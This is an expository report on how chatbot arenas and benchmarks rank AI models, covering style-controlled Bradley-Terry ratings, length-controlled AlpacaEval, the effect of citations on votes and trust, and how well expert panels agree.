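This is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Real votes never fit together as neatly as the example, so a computer searches for the set of β values that makes the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same number to every β changes no prediction, so the site has to pick a reference point. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, sets the average score at 1000 and uses

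score = 1000 + 400β ÷ ln 10

On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

### Adding length and formatting

To adjust for style, the analyst adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

log odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The β values now describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

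LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced this method on Arena, measures the length difference in proportion to the total:

d = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

A gap of 20 tokens is small between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (d = 0.02) but large between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (d = 0.33). LMSYS then standardized d to get z, which is measured in standard deviations.

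Suppose A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, with the same formatting. Then d is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. If d has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 across all battles (an invented figure), z is 2. LMSYS estimated γ for length at 0.249, so the length difference adds 0.498 to A's log odds of winning. Suppose also that A's adjusted score is 30 points lower than B's, which subtracts 0.173. A's log odds are then 0.325, which gives it a 58% chance of winning, compared with 46% if both responses were the same length.

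If A's answers were always this much longer than B's, an ordinary ranking would put A about 57 points ahead, but the adjusted ranking puts it 30 points behind.

The estimate of γ depends on comparing the same models many times. Their answers vary in length from battle to battle, and γ is positive if a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual. The adjustment then applies γ to the usual difference in length between a wordy model and a terse one.

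### From AlpacaEval to sentiment control

The idea of adjusting for length came from AlpacaEval, a test with no human voters, in which a language model compares a new model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a developer could raise the score. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, wins 50% of the time against itself by definition. It won 64.3% when they asked it to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

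Their regression had terms for the model, the difficulty of each instruction and the difference in length. They passed the length difference through a function that levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. The detailed version now won 51.6% and the concise one 41.9%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

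The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = .07). This suggests that the AI judge favored length more than Arena's voters did. The higher correlation provides little evidence about accuracy, because Arena's votes had no reference labels either.

An adjustment can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of one GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the win rate rose from 3.7% without the adjustment to 25.9% with it. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

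Arena introduced its own adjustment in August 2024, after complaints about GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that ranked near the top. In *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the newsletter Interconnects noted that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks in its battles with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude refused more requests.

When LMSYS included length, headers, lists and bold text in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and gained one place on hard prompts.

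In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji and tone to the adjustment. A Google model classified the chatbots' side of each conversation as one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table gives the coefficients from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, length and formatting | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
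| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.003 |

Length predicts votes much more strongly than formatting does. Its coefficient of 0.249 means 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, enough to turn an even match into a 56% chance. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists by nearly three-quarters, because longer answers tend to have more lists.

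A model's rank can depend on which features the regression adjusts for. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th when the regression adjusted for length alone, 8th for formatting alone and 10th for both.

Adjusting for tone as well lowered the ratings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer, so part of the advantage may exist because some good models also write more positive answers.

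Refusals probably contribute to the length coefficient too. A refusal is usually short and usually disappoints the person who asked, and neither analysis had a separate term for it.

### The French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed study of style in an arena. It compares 116 models using 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, from the July 2026 release of Compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. The researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

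They measured five kinds of formatting, along with length, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To measure vocabulary, they slid a 50-word window along the text and averaged the share of distinct words in it. Calculating that share over a whole answer would penalize long answers, which repeat more words.

The table shows how much higher a model's odds of winning were for each standard deviation by which its answer exceeded the other model's on a feature. Each column adjusts for which models wrote the answers.

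| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. Its length figure isn't comparable with Arena's 28%, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in tokens, while LMSYS standardized the proportional difference.

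The findings on bold text and varied vocabulary were the most consistent when the researchers changed the analysis. But varied vocabulary may reflect content as well as style, since an answer can use more different words because it includes the right technical terms or covers more material.

These associations are modest for a single vote. Between evenly matched models, an answer one standard deviation higher in bold text wins about 52.6% of the time, and one with more varied vocabulary wins about 53.9%. The full regression matched 64.2% of the votes it was fitted to, compared with 63.5% for the regression with formatting alone.

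Even so, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. A small stylistic advantage can move a model many places because its style is much the same in every battle, so the advantage adds up, and because many models have similar scores. Adjusting for formatting alone moved some models by more than 20 places but changed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of battles.

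Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it raised a response's odds of winning the vote by 15.8% when the user voted after a single question and by 3.1% after several. Voters who have seen a model handle follow-up questions may rely less on how its answers look. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may also reflect the questions or habits of those who do.

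Zilinskas and colleagues then tested whether adjusting the ranking brings it closer to measures of capability that don't depend on votes. They compared three versions of the ranking with seven outside benchmarks, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
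| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven of these figures, and the full adjustment lowered six. If style were only a distraction from capability, both adjustments should have raised them. With so few models, the differences are too small to show that adjusting makes the ranking worse. For the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the full adjustment runs from −0.199 to +0.005.

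The comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which move furthest on Compar:IA's live site, because they weren't in the Epoch index, so it can't show whether those moves were improvements. Difficult mathematics and programming are also very different from most of what people ask a chatbot, so a model could be better at everyday questions without scoring higher on these tests.

Another possible reason is that capable models use more formatting. In the French data, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw score. If this is partly because strong models organize their answers well, adjusting for formatting removes some of the evidence that they are strong.

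### How length and votes can go together

LMSYS called length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues mostly treated it as a mediator. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them go together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Here are three ways in which a model could write longer answers and win more votes, with arrows running from cause to effect:

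- Padding: model → extra words → vote. The words add nothing, but voters like long answers.
- Explanation: model → extra words → the reader understands the answer → vote. The extra words are the means by which the better answer helps.
- Completeness: model → covers more of the question → vote, and covers more of the question → extra words. The length is only a sign of a fuller answer and has no effect of its own.

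When the extra words are padding or explanation, length is a mediator, because the model determines the length and the length affects the vote. When they make the answer more complete, coverage is a confounder, because it affects both length and votes. Adjusting for length makes sense if the extra words are padding, but if they explain or complete the answer, the adjustment removes credit the model deserves.

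An invented example shows why we can't tell from votes and lengths which of these is happening. Model A gives a complete answer 80% of the time and model B 40% of the time. Complete answers have 400 tokens and incomplete ones 200. When one answer is complete and the other isn't, voters pick the complete one 75% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. A then wins 60% of its battles against B, which gives it a rating lead of about 70 points.

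When the two answers are equally long, each model wins half the time, and when their lengths differ, the longer one wins 75% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A regression that includes length therefore attributes A's whole lead to length and gives both models the same score, even though A gives a complete answer twice as often as B.

Now suppose that the extra 200 tokens are padding, which A adds 80% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that voters pick the longer answer 75% of the time because they like long answers. The votes and lengths could all be the same as before, but the adjusted tie would now be correct rather than A's 70-point lead. More votes wouldn't show which explanation is right, since they would only make the 75% estimate more precise.

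The same problem arises with loading times in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale AI runs an arena inside its own chat application and adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load. Users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, which would be a bias worth removing. But models that reason before answering are also slower, and in Scale AI's data they did better on difficult questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, and it is unclear how much of that drop came from removing bias.

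To separate the explanations, a researcher with reference labels could check whether the longer answers were more often right. An arena could also randomly show the same answer with or without its bold text and headings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them find errors. Padding therefore probably wins some votes, but the experiments don't show how many.

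### Whether to publish an adjusted ranking

The best reason to adjust for length and formatting is that developers respond to rankings. Making answers longer is much easier than making them better, and an unadjusted ranking rewards both. In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one it had entered on Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version was also one of the models that fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

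Users can also change a model's style, for example by asking for shorter answers, but they can't increase its knowledge this way. A comparison at equal length may therefore be more useful than an unadjusted one to someone choosing a model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) present some evidence in *WorldPM* that votes reflect a good deal of taste. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters to predict which answers people upvote on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With more training, the models got better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also got better at picking the correct answer to questions with a known solution. The models didn't get steadily better at predicting subjective preferences, including Arena votes. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since their models' scores came to depend less on it while some of the subjective tests still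 favored it. Votes may also be hard to predict because people disagree.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) proposes another method for AI judges, which is to compare only answers of similar length. This method does not assume a particular mathematical relation between length and winning. It would still give a tie in the invented example, where answers of equal length are equally complete.

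Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on presentation, without implying that either is the true one. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The site applies the adjustment unless the visitor switches it off.

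Arena probably also adjusts its text ranking for style by default. Early in 2025, a copy of its table on Hugging Face still put the raw rank first, with the adjusted rank beside it (1st and 3rd for Grok-3). But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the ranking of models that search the web went back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there. This implies that the other main rankings of written answers adjusted for style by default, and no entry up to late October 2026 reverses that default.

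In the 2026 forum post *Text style control is out of sync* (andreferretti), a user complained that a model in Arena's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, and Arena then updated the data. In April 2026, Arena released its full ranking history with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. Its ranking code is also open.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to had an advantage. Arena added a term to correct for each effect. These corrections are easier to justify than the ones for length and formatting, which are part of the answer and so harder to treat as mere bias. An answer is no better for being on the left, so removing that advantage can't remove any quality.

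### The questions people ask, and the missing labels

Arena voters choose their own questions, so each coefficient is an average over the questions they asked. In the French data, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks, which helps explain why the overall figure was close to zero. Bold text raised the odds by 63.7% for questions about politics and by 15.0% for questions about education, though the estimates for smaller subjects are rough. An arena with different users would produce different coefficients, and so a different adjusted ranking of the same models. On Scale AI's arena, 89% of users have a college degree and only 12.4% of prompts are about programming.

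Style control also doesn't correct for errors that voters miss. If two answers have the same length, formatting and tone, but one contains an invented fact, a voter who doesn't notice the error is as likely to pick that answer as the other.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, explaining that fact-checking is slow and that votes may not always reflect accuracy. Arena draws a random sample of battles, checks the claims in the answers and ranks models on a weighted combination of votes and accuracy. It counts a claim as factual if verifiable information from credible online sources shows it to be true (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). The ranking covers text and search, and visitors have to select it from a menu of corrections.

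This gives an arena something close to a reference label for the first time. But if votes and accuracy are combined in a weighted score, a popular model that makes many false claims can score the same as a less popular one that makes few. Separate columns for votes and accuracy would show which models win more votes than expected for their accuracy.

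## Whether citations make answers look better supported than they are

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers. Citations are well suited to comparing credibility with accuracy because a reader can see at a glance that a claim has a source, and an evaluator can separately check whether the source supports the claim. If irrelevant citations raise readers' belief in a claim as much as supporting ones do, they make the answer look better supported than it is.

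Readers may rarely do this check themselves. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) had 20 people look things up and make plans with Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them.

### Votes on answers with web sources

Search Arena, which opened in March 2025 as part of Chatbot Arena, compares models that search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12,652 votes from the platform's first seven weeks. They added answer features to the Bradley–Terry model, as in style control, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

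They then checked whether the citations supported the claims:

1. They downloaded the web page behind each citation.
2. A language model split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the citation attached to it.
3. The model compared the claim with the page and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.
4. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the regression.

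They did this for only about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, because it was expensive and some pages were hard to download.

The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between evenly matched models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind would win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though 800 conversations may contain too few of them for an effect to show.

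Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence voters, but they call their analysis "purely correlational." Like length, a high number of citations may simply be a sign of a fuller answer. The two coefficients are nearly equal, but the estimates come from 800 votes and each has a standard error of at least 0.07, so the true difference between them could be as large as 0.2. Some of the irrelevant citations were nearly relevant, such as a page on a related subject or one from which the model had inferred slightly too much.

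### Votes by researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same kind of comparison for questions about scientific literature and collected more than 20,000 votes. The 102 researchers who voted in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both models in a battle receive the same 30 excerpts and abstracts from papers and must answer in plain text without bold type or lists.

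A language model again labeled the citations, but with only two labels, one for supporting citations and one for irrelevant or contradicting ones.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | – |

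Answers on SciArena thus did better when their citations supported the text and worse when they didn't, while the number of citations hardly mattered.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's votes, leaving out ties. They also analyzed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which annotators with PhDs chose between answers by two models. They used mixed-effects regression for both datasets. For SciArena, the regression let the effect of each feature vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models.

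They measured the variety of an answer's sources by its entropy:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different papers give a variety of 3, eight citations split evenly among four papers give 2, and eight citations to one paper give 0.

People preferred answers with varied sources but fewer citations in total. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed for each standard deviation by which it exceeded the other answer on a given measure.

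| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 |

The preference for fewer citations may reflect a dislike of repeated citations rather than a desire for fewer sources. The regression holds variety constant, and the simplest way to add citations without adding variety is to cite the same sources again. For example, an answer that cites eight papers twice each has the same variety as one that cites them once each.

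A mismatch is a numbered citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. A reader can spot this without opening a source. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their study doesn't test the main finding from SciArena. They also describe their results as correlations.

### Why the arenas disagree

The estimated effect of the number of citations depends on the choice of statistical model. In the original SciArena analysis, the coefficient of 0.039 corresponds to an increase of about 1 percentage point in an answer's chance of winning. Hou and colleagues found a decrease of 3.5 points in votes from the same site, but they adjusted for variety and for how much unique content each answer had, and they used votes on fewer AI models.

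A difference in statistical method is a less likely explanation for the contrast between Search Arena and SciArena, because both teams added features to a Bradley–Terry regression in much the same way. Differences in how they labeled citations may explain some of the contrast. SciArena's negative coefficient could come mainly from contradicting citations, which Search Arena counted separately.

Search Arena and SciArena differ in both their raters and their tasks. A researcher voting on SciArena may know a cited paper and remember what it found, while a visitor to Search Arena often sees a link to an unfamiliar page. Models on Search Arena find their own sources, whereas both models on SciArena work from the same papers. Search Arena models set to retrieve more material also cite more, so a long list of links there may reflect a more thorough search. Neither team had researchers and ordinary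 users vote on the same answers, so the data can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the task.

### Citations and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews

Citations would be a good reason to trust an answer if they were a sign of accuracy. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested whether they are, using AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians, and got 3,474 usable overviews.

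About half of the overviews' 24,060 statements had citations that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. HallOumi, a model built to compare statements with source documents, classified 47.1% of the checkable statements as supported by a cited page. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

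Automatic checks of this kind make mistakes, and the study shows how to correct for them. Human coders judged 100 of the statements and found 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, or 76.1%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If π is the true share of supported statements, the share HallOumi accepts should be:

0.471 = 0.761π + 0.091(1 − π)

Solving this gives π = 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because the human sample was so small.

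The same kind of error could affect the Search Arena result. HallOumi rejected 46 of the 100 statements, but the human coders judged 16 of those to be supported. If Search Arena's labels were wrong at a similar rate, about a third of its "irrelevant" citations would be supporting ones, which would push the two coefficients closer together.

To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with accuracy alone or with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (ρ = .01 for both). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on the combined measure and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation was slightly higher (.06) among short, single questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. The researchers suggest that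 Google's model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or may write an answer before looking for matching sources.

These correlations probably understate the connection between support and truth. The overviews averaged only about 3.5 checkable statements each, and HallOumi mislabels some of them, so each overview's support score is very rough. Also, 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions, which checking an overview's statements can't detect. The study is good evidence that well-supported overviews aren't better answers overall, but weaker evidence about whether an unsupported statement is more likely to be false than a supported one.

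### Changing only the citations

An experiment could measure how citations affect belief by randomly assigning readers to see the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or no citations. The difference in belief between readers who saw irrelevant citations and those who saw none would be the effect of merely having citations. Comparing supporting with irrelevant citations would show whether readers respond to what the sources contain.

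The experiment needs both right and wrong answers to show whether citations change how well readers tell them apart (sensitivity) or only how readily readers accept an answer (the criterion). To support a wrong answer, a citation has to lead to a page that makes the same mistake.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) came close to this design in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans. Participants saw Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with links and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised the score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

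For seven of the questions, the researchers also prepared a version with one invalid link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the group with links saw three of these versions, chosen at random. Trust was 0.021 points lower for these versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid.

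That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the other links in each answer stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one bad link runs from a loss of about 0.05 points, half the benefit of having links at all, to a slight gain. The estimate for irrelevant links alone is much less precise (−0.009, standard error 0.066). People may also not have noticed the bad link, since they had to click it to find out it was bad.

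In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. These were either the top Google results for the answer's text or links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers called the Google results valid, although a page that ranks highly doesn't necessarily support the answer.

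Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with valid citations 0.394 points more than answers with none, and 0.268 points more than answers with random citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The difference between the two coefficients means that random citations raised trust by only 0.126 points over no citations, which is little more than one standard error. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that even random citations increased trust.

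The gap between valid and random citations is also doubtful. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person correlate at 0.3 (an assumed figure), the standard errors should be almost twice as large. The benefit of valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

Random citations also seem unlikely to have lowered trust that much. Every citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. To lower the overall average by 0.268 points, random citations would have had to lower trust in those answers by nearly 3 points. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people checked, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Checking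 a citation also had no significant effect on trust in later answers. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the groups.

Neither experiment compared right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether citations affect sensitivity. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) did compare right and wrong claims that chatbots made about a dataset.

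In that study, a citation opened a window with the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the program code. Citations therefore seem to have helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones, probably because they could check claims quickly. In the earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people reading the logic questions also had everything they needed to check the explanation.

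People also change their judgments when someone else does the checking for them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowdworkers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful notes about the answers' sources or coverage. Some notes listed supporting passages, and others warned that an answer had no traceable origin. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Because every note was truthful, the experiment can't show whether misleading citations would have shifted as many choices toward the worse answer.

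## Expert panels: setting the correct answer and comparing experts with lay readers

Questions such as when to worry about a baby's cough have no answer key, so researchers usually ask a panel of experts to set the reference label.

Experts also read AI answers, and convincing errors may fool them too. Comparing them with lay raters, who have no professional knowledge of the subject, can show how much expertise protects a reader. But the experts who set the labels shouldn't also be the expert audience for the same answers, because they would be scored against labels their own judgments helped set. Even if three people judged each answer by tossing a coin, each would match the majority 75% of the time.

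### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of a panel's consistency is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two experts give the same verdict. Two experts who both call most answers correct will often agree by luck, so researchers also report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave as many "correct" and "wrong" verdicts as before but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

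The table shows three invented cases in which two physicians each judge 100 answers. Their disagreements split evenly, so both call the same number of answers correct.

| | Half the answers correct | Most correct | Most correct, no error in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| Both say wrong | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% | 90% |
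| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% | 90.5% |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| "Wrong" verdicts that the other physician shares | 80% | 50% | 0% |

In the middle column, each physician calls 90 answers correct. By chance, they would both say "correct" for 81% of answers (0.9 × 0.9) and "wrong" for 1%, so they would agree on 82%. They actually agree on 90%, so κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Raw agreement is higher than in the first column, but κ is lower.

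Some researchers think κ understates agreement when most answers share one verdict, so they use measures that depend less on the mix of verdicts. PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, and Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For the table's last column, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, although the two physicians never agreed that any answer was wrong. That would be a serious problem in a study of convincing errors, which needs a dependable set of wrong answers. The table's bottom row shows the problem directly, and readers can calculate its figures if the panel publishes its raw counts.

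### How often physicians agree

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge five models' written answers to the same 200 questions, taken from German medical students' flashcards. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a mean κ of 0.612.

Two of the models show the effect of a lopsided mix. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from its larger sibling, Gemma 3 27B. But κ was 0.618 for the small model and 0.656 for the large one. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians could agree most of the time just by rejecting nearly everything. (The two κ values are close enough that their order could be due to chance.)

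These physicians had the flashcard's answer on screen as guidance, which probably made them agree more. They could also abstain if they lacked the expertise, and the agreement figures exclude abstentions. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

Agreement is lower for HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark whose questions Agnoli and colleagues put to Google. Its physicians judged whether an AI answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians. For most answers, two physicians judged each criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

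They agreed in the other 77.5%, but 77.0% of all verdicts were "met," so they would have agreed 64.6% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). That gives a κ of only about 0.36. The same figures imply that when one physician said an answer failed a criterion, a second agreed only about half the time.

OpenAI's report on HealthBench gives agreement between physicians as 55% to 75%. That range probably comes from a stricter measure, macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "not met" is much rarer. Agnoli and colleagues recalculated macro-F1 on 3,000 of the verdicts and got 0.681, almost exactly the value implied by the figures above.

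Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in leniency explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians cut the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variance came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and to split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure how good an answer was.

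The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question was ambiguous or left out information that the physician needed. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect (odds ratio 1.01). Benchmark writers can therefore prevent some disputes by including details such as the patient's age and symptoms, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variance.

### Running a panel

A majority vote of several experts is more reliable than one expert's judgment, but adding experts helps less when they make the same mistakes. If the German physicians' mistakes were independent, their 84.1% agreement would mean that each was right about 91% of the time and a majority of three about 98% of the time. Each physician would also match the majority of the other nine about 91% of the time. The actual figure was 88.3%, which suggests that their disagreements cluster on certain answers. Three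 experts are enough for most answers, and extra votes are most useful where the first three split.

Philipp and colleagues used a cheaper method for another 3,600 questions. Two physicians judged each answer, and a tenth physician voted when the two disagreed. They disagreed on 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%), and the extra vote settled 2,537 of them. Only 2.0% of answers across the whole benchmark ended up without a label, which makes the panel look far more united than it was. Because one physician decided those 2,537 labels, any quirk in that person's judgment affects one in seven labels in this set.

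Experts should rate independently before they discuss the answers. If a senior physician persuades the others first, κ will be high but won't show whether they would have agreed independently. The German physicians never discussed the answers. Experts can safely discuss practice material that isn't part of the study. In Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, raters scored the same practice consultations, worked through their differences and then fixed the scoring rules before the study began. After independent rating, experts can meet to settle disagreements using the medical literature, as long as the original votes stay on record.

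Experts will still disagree about some answers after that meeting, so "disputed" should be one of the possible labels. Forcing each disputed answer into "right" or "wrong" produces some false labels, which make readers look worse than they are. For example, readers who accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28. If one in ten of the answers labeled "right" is wrong, and one in ten of those labeled "wrong" is right, these readers will seem to accept 86% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.98. Leaving out disputed answers avoids this, but readers probably do better than usual on the clearer answers that remain. A benchmark can report readers' verdicts on disputed answers separately.

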